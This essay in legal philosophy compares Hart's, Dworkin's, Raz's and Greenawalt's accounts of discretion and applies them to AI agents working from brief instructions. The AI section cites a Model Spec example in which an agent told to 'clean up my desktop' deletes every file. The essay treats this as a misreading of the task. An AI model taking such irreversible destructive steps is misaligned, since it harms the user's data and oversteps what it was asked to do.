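# Discretion as a Matter of Degree: From Judges to AI Agents

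## Dworkin's strong and weak discretion, and what an AI agent is told to do

In legal philosophy, discretion is the room for choice that someone has when deciding under standards set by an authority, as a judge does under statutes, a sergeant under orders, or an official under regulations. Since the 1960s, philosophers of law have argued about how much discretion judges have and what kind of thing it is. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that on any given issue the authority's standards either bind the decision-maker or leave the decision-maker free. Others hold that standards bind more or less tightly, so discretion comes in degrees. This disagreement also bears on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or making purchases. People often instruct them briefly and leave much unsaid.

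One such instruction appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), where a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI lists this as a case of misunderstanding the task, and few people would disagree, although the user never mentioned deletion. The instruction also leaves open whether to sort the files by date or by project, what to call the folders, and whether an old screenshot counts as clutter. It seems natural to say either that the agent is bound on some of these points and free on others, or that it is bound more tightly on some than on others. These two answers belong to different accounts of discretion.

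### Hart on open texture

The argument about discretion began with judges. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) compared two ways of teaching a standard. One father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. Another tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The first child has to guess which details matter, such as which hand he uses, how quickly he removes the hat, and whether he may put it back on inside. The second father's rule seems to remove the need to guess.

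Hart argued that rules leave more discretion than one might think. General words have plain cases on which everyone agrees. A motor-car, for example, is clearly a vehicle. But it is unclear whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car, which share some features with the plain case and lack others. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt without removing it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. In the doubtful cases, he thought, whoever applies the rule makes something like "a choice between open alternatives".

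Better drafting would not close the gap, for two reasons that Hart called handicaps. Lawmakers are ignorant of fact, since they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and partly for that reason their aims are indeterminate. Those who banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of drivers, but not whether it matters more than the pleasure of children with toy cars, because nobody had raised that question. A legislator who fixes the meaning of "vehicle" for all future cases settles the question without having considered it.

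Hart also saw that some rules leave more open than others. A rule against killing has few exceptions and few doubtful cases. A statute that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" settles the extremes, such as a rate that holds the public to ransom, and leaves nearly everything in between to an administrative body. The duty to take due care is similar. Hart wrote that the discretion which language leaves "may be very wide", but he did not work out a theory of what it means for discretion to be wider or narrower.

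The American legal theorist Lon Fuller was an early critic of Hart's picture. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes their 1958 debate as a contest between Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones, and Fuller's claim that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. If Fuller was right, a rule's unstated purpose can create doubt about a case that its words seem to settle. It also seems possible for the purpose to settle a case that the words leave open.

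In Hart's view, judges sometimes make law. In the *Postscript* to the book's second edition, published posthumously in 1994, he wrote that every legal system has cases in which the law dictates no decision either way, so the judge must exercise discretion. This power is narrower than a legislature's because the judge can use it only to decide the case at hand, under many constraints, and must have general reasons for the result. Judges usually proceed by analogy, looking for a principle that the existing law already supports. Hart thought that this postpones the choice but doesn't eliminate it, because in a hard case different principles support competing analogies.

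Dworkin made three complaints about this account, and Hart answered each in the *Postscript*. Dworkin said that it misdescribes what happens in court, where lawyers and judges talk as if the law already contained the answer. Hart replied that such talk is partly ritual, and that eminent judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo had said otherwise in their more reflective writing. Dworkin also thought it undemocratic for judges, who are mostly unelected, to make law. Hart pointed out that legislatures routinely delegate limited powers to the executive. Finally, Dworkin objected that the losing party suffers under a law that did not exist when the dispute arose. Hart answered that where the law is unsettled, there is no justified expectation to disappoint. This seems his weakest reply, since a defendant might reasonably expect to owe nothing where no existing law required payment.

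### Three senses of discretion

Dworkin opened his attack in "The Model of Rules" (1967) by asking what people mean when they say that an official has discretion. He observed that the word applies only where someone has to make decisions under standards set by another authority. He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut because it exists only as an open area surrounded by a belt of restriction. So it always makes sense to ask under which standards, and from which authority, a person has discretion. A lieutenant's order may leave a sergeant free to choose, for example, while army regulations still govern the choice.

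He then separated three senses of the word and called two of them weak. In the first weak sense, a person has discretion when an order calls for judgment. For example, a sergeant whose orders are to choose his five most experienced soldiers for a patrol cannot apply them mechanically, because experience could mean years of service or time under fire. In the second, a person has discretion when nobody has the authority to correct their decision. In baseball, the second-base umpire decides whether the ball or the runner arrived first, and has this kind of discretion if the head umpire has no power to substitute a different view. The rules still bind the second-base umpire, who can get the call wrong even though it is final.

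A person has discretion in the strong sense when no standard set by the authority in question binds the decision. The sergeant has it if he is told to take any five men. A judge at a dog show has it over whether to examine Airedales before boxers, if the rules of the show prescribe no order. In both cases the decision is open because the standards do not cover it, not because they are vague or hard to apply.

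The word "discretion" in an order does not show which of these senses its author meant. Dworkin imagined a lieutenant who tells a sergeant to pick the five men he considers most experienced, and adds that the sergeant has discretion in choosing them. The addition must mean that the lieutenant will not review the choice. It can hardly mean that the choice takes judgment, since the order already made that plain, and it can't mean that the sergeant may take anyone, since he must still choose by experience.

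Dworkin insisted that ordinary standards of sense and fairness apply to nearly everything people do, including decisions made with strong discretion. A sergeant who may take any five men can still choose stupidly, carelessly or out of malice, and the dog-show judge who starts with a long line of boxers while three Airedales wait has made a mistake. But the sergeant has not disobeyed anyone, and the judge has not denied any contestant a decision they had a right to. If a sergeant is ordered to take the most experienced men and takes five friends fresh from training, he may also have chosen stupidly, but the lieutenant's first complaint will be that he disobeyed.

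Dworkin drew these distinctions to argue against legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on social facts such as enactment and judicial practice. Positivists said that judges have discretion when the rules don't settle a case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* sets out Dworkin's reasoning about this claim. It is trivially true if it means that judges use judgment, and false if it means that nobody can reverse them, since Congress or a constitutional amendment can undo even the Supreme Court's work. The claim is worth disputing only in the strong sense of discretion, and Dworkin thought it was mistaken in that sense.

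His reason was that law contains principles as well as rules. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a murderer inherit under his victim's will, although the statutes on wills, read literally, gave him the property. The court relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. If such principles are part of the law, they still bind a judge when the rules don't settle a case. Like the sergeant who must find the most experienced men, the judge then has a standard to apply, even if applying it is difficult and the result is open to dispute.

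### What is binary in the scheme

Dworkin's test applies to one issue and one authority at a time. A decision-maker has strong discretion on an issue if no standard from that authority purports to govern the decision, and lacks it otherwise. A standard that does purport to govern the decision rules out strong discretion even if the standard is vague, sensible people disagree about how to apply it, or no one reviews the result.

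Dworkin's test puts two sergeants in exactly the same position when the same order purports to govern both their choices, even if one choice is much harder. Two sergeants might each be ordered to take their five most experienced men. The first, with five veterans and thirty recruits, can choose in a minute. The second, with thirty-five men of nearly equal service, might spend the evening choosing and still feel that several different patrols would have satisfied the order equally well.

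Dworkin accepted that such cases differ in some way. He thought one could properly say that a sergeant's orders left "a great deal of discretion", for instance to a listener who does not know that the orders were vague or hard to carry out. But he placed this remark under the first weak sense, where "a great deal" measures how much judgment the task demands. On his account, then, weak discretion can vary while the order binds the sergeant just as much.

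This is the main disagreement between Dworkin and those who think discretion comes in degrees. For Dworkin, the second sergeant has a harder time finding out what the order requires. A critic can reply that the order requires less of him, since the order may not determine which five he should take from thirty-five nearly equal men. Which description is better depends partly on whether the sergeant has a correct answer to find. Dworkin was unusually confident that legal questions have correct answers. According to Hart's *Postscript*, Dworkin held that every meaningful question about what the law is has a single right answer, with trivial exceptions. Someone less confident of this has less reason to treat all the latitude in a vague order as mere difficulty in finding out what it requires.

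The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection. If discretion to make law required freedom from all legal standards, not even Congress would have it, because the Constitution always constrains what Congress does. Congress could not, for example, set one speed limit for men and another for women. On this view, a lawmaker has discretion when no standard dictates a single answer, even if many other standards apply. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but Dworkin has a reply because he tied strong discretion to particular issues. Congress may be free to choose between limits of 65 and 70 miles an hour even though it must treat the sexes alike. He treated "limited" discretion along these lines in a footnote, and he later defended his general position against the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. It is less clear that every partly constrained choice divides so cleanly into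 a bound issue and a free one.

### AI agents and their instructions

An AI agent also decides under standards that others set, most obviously the user's instruction. Hart's two handicaps largely apply to instructions too. A user who asks for a clean desktop has probably not looked through every file, and has never considered whether a tidy screen is worth losing a half-written letter. Much of the guidance must therefore come from implied norms, which are standards that govern the task without being stated in the instruction. These include purposes, such as being able to find things again, and ordinary practices, such as not throwing away another person's papers. Implied norms are especially important for agents because some actions are hard to undo. OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples.

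The AI's developer also sets standards, and may publish them in a model specification. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) calls the company's specification a "public description of how we want our models to behave" and adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's rules overrode application developers' instructions, which in turn overrode users' instructions. Guidelines ranked lowest, and context alone could override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

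OpenAI expects an agent to fill gaps in its instructions while keeping side effects under control. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what the agent should weigh against finishing the job quickly and well: avoiding irreversible steps, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, and sparing people bad surprises. The company says that no single mechanical rule covers such cases, which is very close to Dworkin's first weak sense of discretion. The October 2026 text, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against both following instructions only literally, which fails in cases users did not foresee, and privately deciding what a person "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's.

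Dworkin's question about whose standards are at issue becomes practical when an agent answers to several authorities. The user's four-word instruction doesn't mention deletion, but the developer's guidance on side effects plainly applies to it. An agent could thus have strong discretion relative to the instruction and none relative to the specification. The answer can also change with the conversation. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 revision changed the control of side effects from a rule no user could override to a default that users can explicitly set aside.

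Another feature of the revision poses a bigger problem for the yes-or-no test. Care is one of the five values that now organize the document, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes following relevant social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Dworkin kept general standards of good sense separate from the authority's own standards, which is why the sergeant could be stupid without being disobedient. A developer that writes such standards into its specification makes them its own. An agent that gives a folder a useless name then falls short of something the authority asked for, so it has strong discretion over very little.

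Yet choosing a folder name still looks much freer than choosing to delete a file. A defender of Dworkin can say that naming the folder only requires judgment on which people differ, or that a narrower choice, such as between two equally good names, is entirely free. Someone who thinks discretion comes in degrees will say that the standards constrain the deletion more tightly, but then has to explain what makes one constraint tighter than another. The dispute is over which account better describes how far instructions and implied norms determine what an agent does.

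## Raz on specific and unspecific standards

Some constraints may be tighter than others because their standards are more specific. Joseph Raz took this approach in *Legal Principles and the Limits of Law* (1972), a Yale Law Journal article responding to Dworkin's "The Model of Rules". Dworkin had divided legal standards into rules and principles, and argued that they work in logically different ways. Raz answered that they differ in degree, and that judges who apply principles still often have discretion.

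### Riggs v. Palmer and the weight of principles

On Dworkin's view, a rule either applies to a case or does not. If the fine for driving faster than 55 miles an hour is $200, a driver who went faster owes $200 unless an exception covers him. A principle gives the judge a reason to decide one way, but other principles may outweigh it.

In *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (1972), his reply to Raz, Dworkin offered a way to tell rules from principles. Suppose a lawyer states the rule against assault with all its exceptions. If someone who committed an assault turns out not to be guilty although no exception applies, either the lawyer's statement was wrong or the law has changed. But the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong can correctly state the law even though some people do profit from their wrongs. Under the rules of adverse possession, for instance, a person who wrongly occupies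 someone else's land for long enough can become its owner. Those rules don't refute the principle, and Dworkin thought they even reflect it, since the law might have required a much shorter occupation if the principle had carried no weight.

His best-known example was the murderer's inheritance in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Waldron (2025), in *Back to Principles*, recounts the facts. In April 1882 Francis Palmer, who owned a farm in northern New York, died after drinking rum that contained strychnine. His will left the farm to his grandson Elmer, whom a jury convicted of second-degree murder. Elmer spent a few years in a reformatory, was paroled and claimed his inheritance. His aunts sued to stop him. The lower courts found for Elmer because the law of wills contained no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court found for the aunts.

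Judge Robert Earl gave two reasons for this result. The first was the legislation's purpose. In the opinion, as printed in the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, he called it "inconceivable" that the legislature meant its inheritance laws to benefit someone who murdered an ancestor to inherit sooner. The second was that fundamental maxims of the common law control the effect of all laws and contracts, including the maxim that nobody may "acquire property by his own crime". The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* adds that Earl relied on a recent Supreme Court decision that barred a man from collecting insurance on the life of a person he had murdered. Judge John Gray dissented because he thought the legislature had laid down exactly how people make, alter and revoke wills, and that the court had to follow "the rigid rules of law".

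As Waldron points out, the case would have been easy without the principle about wrongdoing, since the will was valid and the statute was clear. The principle made the case hard, and the majority had to judge that it outweighed the principles on Gray's side. These included giving statutes their proper effect so that people can rely on them, and perhaps requiring the law to specify punishments explicitly.

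Dworkin can accept that weight is a matter of degree without conceding that standards bind more or less tightly. On his account, the reasons that go into a decision differ in weight, but the duty to follow the balance of those reasons has no degrees. A judge who finds that one principle slightly outweighs another has the same duty to decide accordingly as a judge who finds the balance overwhelming.

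### Raz's scale of specificity

Raz objected first that rules can conflict and have weight too. Someone who accepts the rules that one must never lie and must always keep promises might have to choose between them. The criminal law prohibits assault but permits it in self-defense, and Raz saw this as a conflict that judges resolve by giving more weight to self-defense.

Dworkin had a good answer to the legal example. A rule that makes an exception to another rule doesn't conflict with it, and a judge who accepts a plea of self-defense doesn't weigh it against the prohibition. He argued that in the moral example, most people have accepted two principles rather than two rules. Someone who accepted both as absolute rules could not claim to still follow both after breaking one.

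A court that overrules an established common-law rule is a harder case for Dworkin, because the court seems to have weighed the rule and found it too light. Dworkin replied that the court weighs the principles for keeping the rule, such as respect for precedent, against the principles for dropping it. This is plausible, but it makes his distinction between rules and principles hard to refute, because he can always attribute a rule's apparent weight to the principles behind it.

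Raz himself distinguished rules, which prescribe relatively specific acts, from principles, which prescribe highly unspecific ones. An act is highly unspecific if people can perform it in many quite different ways on any given occasion. Smoking is a specific act because there are only a few ways to smoke, and they are much alike. Promoting human happiness is highly unspecific because a person can do it by nursing a sick neighbor, paying for a school or telling a good joke. Acts can have any degree of specificity between these extremes, so Raz concluded that there is no sharp line between rules and principles and that many standards fall near the border.

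Dworkin's distinction concerns the force of a standard in argument and Raz's concerns its content, so a principle can be specific and a rule unspecific. A Verfassungsblog article on unwritten constitutional norms observes that most jurists can think of a fairly precise principle and a notoriously abstract rule. Dworkin discussed an abstract standard of this sort, that unreasonable restraints of trade are invalid. The word "unreasonable" leaves a great deal open, but he still called the standard a rule because every unreasonable restraint is invalid, whatever other reasons there may be for enforcing it.

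Even the difference in force may be one of degree. *A unifying view on rules and principles*, a summary of work that Verheij, Hage and van den Herik published in 1998, treats each as a connection between a condition and a consequence. On this view, a rule and a principle work the same way in isolation and differ only when other standards bear on the case.

Dworkin also attacked Raz's scale, arguing that whether a group of acts counts as varied or uniform depends on how one describes them. Raz treated the duty to keep promises as a rule, yet people can promise to do almost anything, so acts of keeping promises are extremely varied. Raz gave a law instructing officials to protect freedom of speech as an example of a principle, yet officials would carry it out by giving orders and casting votes, which are fairly uniform acts. Dworkin said that Raz's distinction is unusable without a theory of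 which description to use.

This is a serious objection to a general ranking of standards, but it is weaker when the decision itself makes clear how to describe the options. A sergeant choosing a patrol has to decide which men go, so it is natural to describe his options as lists of men. It is then fairly clear how much an order leaves open, even if nobody can say in general whether keeping a promise is a more specific act than protecting free speech.

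### How standards leave room for choice

Suppose the sergeant has thirty-five men and must send five. If the lieutenant orders him to take the five who have served longest, and there are no ties, only one patrol complies. If the order is to take any five who have been under fire, and twelve men have, 792 patrols comply. If it is to take any five men, 324,632 do. Each order prescribes a less specific act than the one before and leaves a larger permitted set, meaning the options that the standards in force do not rule out. The later orders require less of the sergeant, but they add no doubt or difficulty.

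Unspecific standards leave more room for choice when they require something, but they tend to leave less when they forbid something. A duty to smoke would leave few ways of complying, while a ban on smoking leaves a person free to do nearly everything else. A ban on reducing human happiness would forbid far more acts, because people can reduce happiness in so many ways. Several unspecific standards may also together exclude every option but one, which is roughly what Dworkin thought happened in *Riggs*.

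Raz also treated vagueness as a source of discretion. Vagueness differs from a lack of specificity. "Take any five men" is unspecific but precise, while "take the five most experienced men" is meant to pick out one patrol but does not settle what counts as experience. With a vague standard, some options clearly comply, some clearly don't, and for others there may be no answer. Timothy Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that such indeterminacy affects many cases, and that it comes from the law's other resources as well as from its language. If so, a judge cannot count on the principles behind a vague statute to resolve its vagueness, since they may be vague too.

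The law also often leaves the weights of principles unsettled. Legal systems have standard ways of resolving conflicts between enacted rules, such as preferring the later rule or the one from the higher authority. Nino (1980), in *Dworkin and Legal Positivism*, pointed out that these methods are useless for principles that judges accept for their moral content. For example, nobody could sensibly argue that the principle against profiting from wrongdoing prevails because it is more recent than its rival.

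Raz thought that unsettled weights extend discretion in two ways. A judge has to decide how important each principle is compared with the others, and how much the court's decision in this case would serve or damage each one. In *Riggs*, the judges had to compare the principle against profiting from wrongdoing with fidelity to statutes. They also had to consider how much denying one murderer his inheritance would damage fidelity to statutes. A judge might think that fidelity is usually more important and still decide against Elmer, because the damage to it in this case would be small.

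Even the scope of a principle can be unclear. Waldron notes that principles have no official wording, and that Earl's maxims refer to fraud, wrong, iniquity and crime. Murder for an inheritance falls under all of them. But when legislatures later tried to write the principle into statutes, people disagreed about whether it should cover every degree of homicide. One difficult case is a woman who kills a violent husband and would otherwise receive her share of their matrimonial property.

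The law can reduce this latitude without removing it. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of the test American courts use to decide whether a state's courts can fairly hear a case against an outside defendant. Courts are to consider the interests of the defendant, the plaintiff and the state, along with judicial efficiency and public policy. A list like this guides a court more than a bare instruction to be fair, and it would give more guidance if it included the relative weight of each factor. The Lexicon therefore treats guidance and constraint as varying from one standard to another.

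### What Raz claimed about discretion

Raz argued that when a judge has discretion, the law rules out some decisions but does not single out one as correct. For example, a statute that sets a minimum and maximum sentence rules out any sentence outside that range but lets the judge choose within it.

Raz says outright that the specificity of standards is a matter of degree, but the claim that discretion is also a matter of degree is partly an inference from his article. On his definition, a judge either has discretion or lacks it, depending on whether the law determines one correct decision. He also describes the scope of discretion as something that can grow, which implies that a judge may have more or less of it. But he does not develop this into a graded account, on which standards constrain a choice more or less tightly, and he gives no method for comparing the discretion of two judges.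 The example of prohibitions shows that such a method could not infer the amount of discretion from the specificity of the standards alone.

Raz also held that a judge with discretion must still decide for reasons. Even where the law gives no specific direction, a judge has a legal duty to decide as he thinks best, which he violates by tossing a coin. He has discretion when the law requires him to act on the reasons he believes are correct, rather than dictating which reasons he must act on, so two judges may properly rely on different reasons and reach different results.

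This creates a difficulty for Dworkin's original definition of strong discretion as freedom from the authority's standards. On Raz's view, a judge who decides arbitrarily breaks the law, unlike the sergeant who may take any five men. A legal standard therefore governs everything a judge decides, so if the 1967 definition is read literally, no judge ever has strong discretion. But a duty to act on one's best reasons does little to settle who should win, and two conscientious judges could obey it and reach opposite decisions.

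In 1972 Dworkin reworded the definition so that a person has discretion in the strong sense when the standards that impose duties on him do not purport to impose any duty "as to a particular decision". His example was a tenant whose lease lets him choose whether to renew. This version avoids the difficulty, because a judge can have a general duty to give reasons without having a duty to decide for either side. It also brings Dworkin closer to Raz, and their main remaining disagreement is about how often the law fails to require a particular decision.

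### Dworkin's three possibilities

Dworkin accused Raz of moving from one sense of discretion to another. Raz had argued that judges disagree about principles, and especially about their weight. Dworkin agreed that they do and that they must therefore use judgment, but he denied that this leaves them without a duty to decide a particular way.

Raz's argument concerns a judge who has not yet begun to research a difficult case. The law, taken as a whole, may require a decision for the plaintiff, require a decision for the defendant, or permit either, and she may not know which. If she cannot tell which side the law requires her to favor, it does not follow that the law lets her favor either. That the law permits either decision is a further claim, and she can be just as uncertain about it. Similarly, a man who has forgotten whether his appointment is on Monday or Tuesday cannot conclude that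 either day will do.

Dworkin found only two assumptions that would justify inferring that judges are free to choose when the law is in doubt, and he rejected both. The first was that a duty cannot exist if it is controversial. But a vegetarian may claim that everyone has a duty not to kill animals for food while knowing that most people disagree. The claim may be false, but not merely because people disagree with it. The second was that every legal system contains a rule giving judges discretion in hard cases. Dworkin said that English and American law contain no such explicit rule, and that judges do not behave as if they had implicitly accepted one.

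He illustrated this with a dispute about the British constitution. Suppose Parliament passed a law stating that only a two-thirds majority could repeal it, and a later Parliament repealed it by a simple majority. Some judges would think they had a duty to recognize the repeal, and others would think they had a duty not to. Neither side would say judges were free to choose.

Dworkin did think that the law sometimes permits either decision. Judges conclude this when they sentence within a statutory range or devise certain remedies, and they then talk about what they should do rather than what they must do. But he insisted that anyone who says a judge has this freedom must argue for it, and that judges don't have it by default whenever the arguments for the two sides run out.

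Dworkin's reply shows that disagreement among judges about what the law requires does not prove that they are free to decide either way. It is less clear that the reply defeats Raz's argument from vagueness, which holds that in some cases the law requires neither decision, so judges have nothing to find out. That argument does not depend on judges disagreeing. To rebut it, Dworkin needs to show that the law usually does contain an answer.

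Dworkin thought that principles belong to the law with the weights that the soundest justification of the legal system as a whole gives them. Two lawyers might disagree, for example, about whether old precedents should count for less than recent ones. One says precedent serves equal treatment, which matters less as the years between two cases increase. The other says it serves predictability, so age is irrelevant. He believed that arguments about legal practice and political morality can show that one view is better, even if the lawyers never agree.

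Nino doubted that adding principles to the law removes its gaps, since principles may themselves be vague, may conflict, and may not cover every case. Waldron makes a similar objection, pointing out that legislators with opposed convictions have enacted the law over many years. He compares the result to an untidy compost heap. A skilled lawyer may extract a coherent set of principles that favors her client, but the opposing lawyer may be able to do the same. Neither objection proves that any particular case lacks a best answer, and Earl's decision may have been correct. But the objections show that Dworkin is not entitled to assume that every case has an answer, just as his opponents are not entitled to infer from disagreement that there is none.

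Nino also pointed out that Dworkin's list leaves out gaps in the law. A law that authorizes a judge to decide either way gives a definite answer, that both decisions are legally acceptable, whereas a law with a gap gives no answer, and the judge has to rely on considerations that are not yet part of the law. Nino thought that positivists such as Hart had gaps in mind, and that Dworkin was wrong to accuse them of treating every hard case as a grant of permission. A critic can therefore show that a judge is free by showing that the law does not settle the matter, without finding a rule that permits the judge to choose.

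None of this rules out a graded account. Dworkin's possibilities fit a lawsuit that one of two parties must win, where the law permits either one result or both. Sentencing, which he accepted as an example of real discretion, can leave many permissible results. It would be odd to deny that a judge who may impose between two and twenty years in prison has more discretion than one who may impose between two and three, though both are free to choose. In a case like *Riggs*, with only two results available, the degree of discretion would have to depend on something else, perhaps how strongly the law favors one side. It could not depend on how much the judges disagree, because the law would have bound the court just as tightly if Gray had persuaded another judge to join his dissent. A critic who thinks the judges were free has to argue that the law itself left both results open, for instance because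 the principles were evenly balanced or impossible to compare.

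## Greenawalt on decisions that could properly go either way

In *Discretion and Judicial Decision* (1975), a Columbia Law Review article, the American legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt asked whether judges can ever properly resolve a legal issue in more than one way. He was interested in judges who have finished their research. A judge who has not yet done her research may not know which side the law favors, but as Dworkin pointed out in 1972, that does not make her free to choose. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, takes from Greenawalt's article his definition of discretion, under which a judge has discretion when she has consulted all the relevant legal materials and is still "left free by the law to decide one way or another".

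### Freedom after the research is done

Greenawalt defines discretion by results, and Christie's *An Essay on Discretion* (1986) cites him among writers who associate it with variability of result. Schneider equates Greenawalt's definition with Dworkin's strong discretion. It fits Dworkin's 1972 wording of that term better than the original wording, since a judge may have to apply a dozen standards and find that together they allow either result. Writers still disagree about how often judges have this freedom and how anyone could tell.

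Greenawalt's definition doesn't explain how to tell whether a decision could properly go either way. One might look for three conditions that it doesn't mention: no available procedure shows which result is correct, informed lawyers disagree about the result, and neither decision would widely be considered a failure of duty. A case that meets all three is a natural candidate for the definition.

An easy legal question meets none of them. Dorf (2010), in *Is the Right Answers Thesis Superfluous?*, gives the example of how many witnesses the US Constitution requires to convict someone of treason who has not confessed. The answer is two, which anyone can look up and lawyers agree on. A judge who accepted a single witness would have failed to do her job.

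The condition about failure of duty is different from having the final word, though the two are easy to confuse. Maurice Rosenberg, whose work on trial judges Christie discusses, said that a judge whose rulings are protected from appeal has "a right to be wrong". But she still has a duty to decide correctly, as Dworkin's umpire does.

### Degrees of disagreement and degrees of freedom

At least two of the conditions are matters of degree. A tenth of informed lawyers may disagree with the rest, or half may, and a decision may look like a failure of duty to a few critics or to nearly everyone. Procedures can also narrow a decision without fully determining it. Foy (2010), in *On Judicial Discretion in Statutory Interpretation*, argues that the usual methods of reading statutes almost always set plausible boundaries, but sometimes give no persuasive reason to prefer one reading within them.

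On Greenawalt's definition, discretion has no degrees, because the law either leaves a judge free to decide either way or does not. A more even split among lawyers might make it more likely that the law leaves her free, but it would not make her any freer. Likewise, the number of dissenters in *Riggs* doesn't change how tightly the law binds. A graded account needs a further claim, for example that her freedom partly consists in how little others could fairly reproach her for either decision.

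Schneider also treats discretion as a matter of degree, but his scale measures how much direction the law gives a judge. He puts discretion, as Greenawalt defines it, at one end and specific, binding rules at the other. Dworkin's principles lie in between because they direct a judge less than rules do, but more than leaving the decision to her would. Schneider treats Dworkin's two weak senses of discretion as more directive versions of it. How much direction the law gives can differ from how much lawyers agree. They may read a detailed statute in opposite ways, yet all agree that some outrageous act violates a vague standard of fairness.

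### The right-answer thesis

Dworkin thought that no amount of disagreement shows that the law leaves a judge free. In *No Right Answer?*, he imagined a statute that invalidates "sacrilegious contracts" (Dworkin, 1978). Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is deeply divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious. Very few of the legislators had thought about this when they voted, and they are now evenly split. Dworkin argued that there may still be a right answer, and that if there is, the judge has a duty to decide accordingly. He compared the question to whether Richard III murdered the princes, which he either did or did not do, even though we are uncertain which.

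This reasoning depends on how lawyers use certain concepts. If a contract is valid, judges have at least a prima facie duty to enforce it, and if it is not valid, they have a similar duty to refuse. Dworkin called such concepts dispositive and thought civil liability and crime work the same way. A legal system could add a third category. It might, for example, treat contracts as "inchoate" when the younger party is between sixteen and twenty, and let the judge enforce them or not as she thinks best. But lawyers don't talk as if contract law had such a category. Dworkin accepted that judges do have this kind of choice on other matters, such as whether to grant an early adjournment.

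A critic can say, without using a third category, that in some cases it is neither true nor false that the contract is valid. Dworkin examined three arguments for this claim.

One argument is that the statute settles nothing about Sunday contracts because "sacrilegious" is a vague word. Dworkin replied that a statute's legal effect depends both on what its words mean and on how judges should interpret vague words, a question that may have a right answer. For example, a legal system might hold that a vague statute changes the law only in cases its words indisputably cover. Tom's contract would then be valid because it is unclear whether it is sacrilegious. Dworkin did not recommend this rule, but it shows that a vague statute need not leave the result open.

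Dworkin showed what is wrong with another argument, which relies on legal positivism. The argument is that law exists only because of what people have done, and lawmakers have ordered judges neither to enforce Sunday contracts nor to refuse, so Tom's contract seems neither valid nor invalid. But positivists usually hold that a contract is valid exactly when lawmakers have acted in a way that makes it valid. If lawmakers have done nothing to make Tom's contract valid, it is not valid, and the question has an answer.

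Positivists could avoid this result if lawyers followed stricter rules about what they may assert. Dworkin imagined scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person, but call a statement about him true only if Dickens wrote or implied it, and false only if Dickens denied it or implied its denial. Many statements about David would then be neither true nor false. Law could work like this too, but positivism alone can't establish whether it does in a particular country, because that depends on how the country's lawyers argue.

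The third argument, which Dworkin thought had been the most influential, relies on controversy. It assumes what he called the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a statement cannot be true unless it can be demonstrated once all the hard facts are known, so that anyone who understood it and still rejected it would be irrational. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about how people behave and think. Reasonable lawyers could know all of these and still disagree about Tom's contract, so the thesis implies that there is no right answer. Dworkin saw no reason to accept the thesis unless hard facts are the only facts. If slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks about it, a statement can be true even though nobody can demonstrate it in this way.

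Dworkin described a more liberal version of the game about David Copperfield, without trying to prove that there are moral facts. The players may assert something about David if it explains what he said and did better than its denial would. They often agree, and when they disagree they can tell strong arguments from weak ones. A skeptical philosopher tells them that there are no facts about which explanation is better. If he joined in, he would probably come to think some of their arguments were better than others, and it is hard to see why he should give up that belief when he stops playing. Dworkin thought law resembles this game. On his theory, a claim about the law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it better than it supports the contrary claim.

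The comparison makes it plausible that some legal questions have answers nobody can demonstrate, but it does not show that all of them do, and Dworkin did not say so. Nothing Dickens wrote bears on whether David had type-A blood, for example, so the players should neither assert nor deny it. Dworkin thought that legal questions with no right answer, if any exist, must be extremely rare in American and British law, because two justifications would have to fit an enormous body of settled law equally well and neither could be better as political morality.

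This is convincing if an open case requires an exact tie. But two sides can also be hard to compare without being tied. Suppose a sergeant can't say whether a soldier with long service is more experienced than one who has spent more time under fire. If the two were exactly equal, one more week of service would make the first soldier more experienced, yet the sergeant would probably be just as unsure. Cases like this could be common even if exact ties are not. Dworkin acknowledged that some kind of incommensurability might leave a hard case without a right answer, but he thought critics needed a philosophical argument for this and that nobody had yet given one.

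Coleman and Leiter, in *Determinacy, Objectivity, and Authority*, offer Dworkin some support. They argue that judicial practice, as people ordinarily understand it, presupposes that legal facts are objective in some sense. If so, a judge who looks for the right answer to a hard case is relying on a presupposition of her practice, though it could still be false in some of the cases she decides.

### What others can hold a judge to

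Someone who sympathizes with Greenawalt can grant much of this and still distinguish the judge's own view of her duty from what others can hold her to. The judge in Tom's case has to ask which decision the law better supports, because asking whether lawyers would forgive her for either one would not help her decide. If she concludes that the contract is valid, she will think she has a duty to enforce it. Her critics may think she is mistaken, but if they cannot demonstrate this and many informed lawyers agree with her, they can hardly accuse her of failing in her duty. From their point of view, the decision could properly have gone either way.

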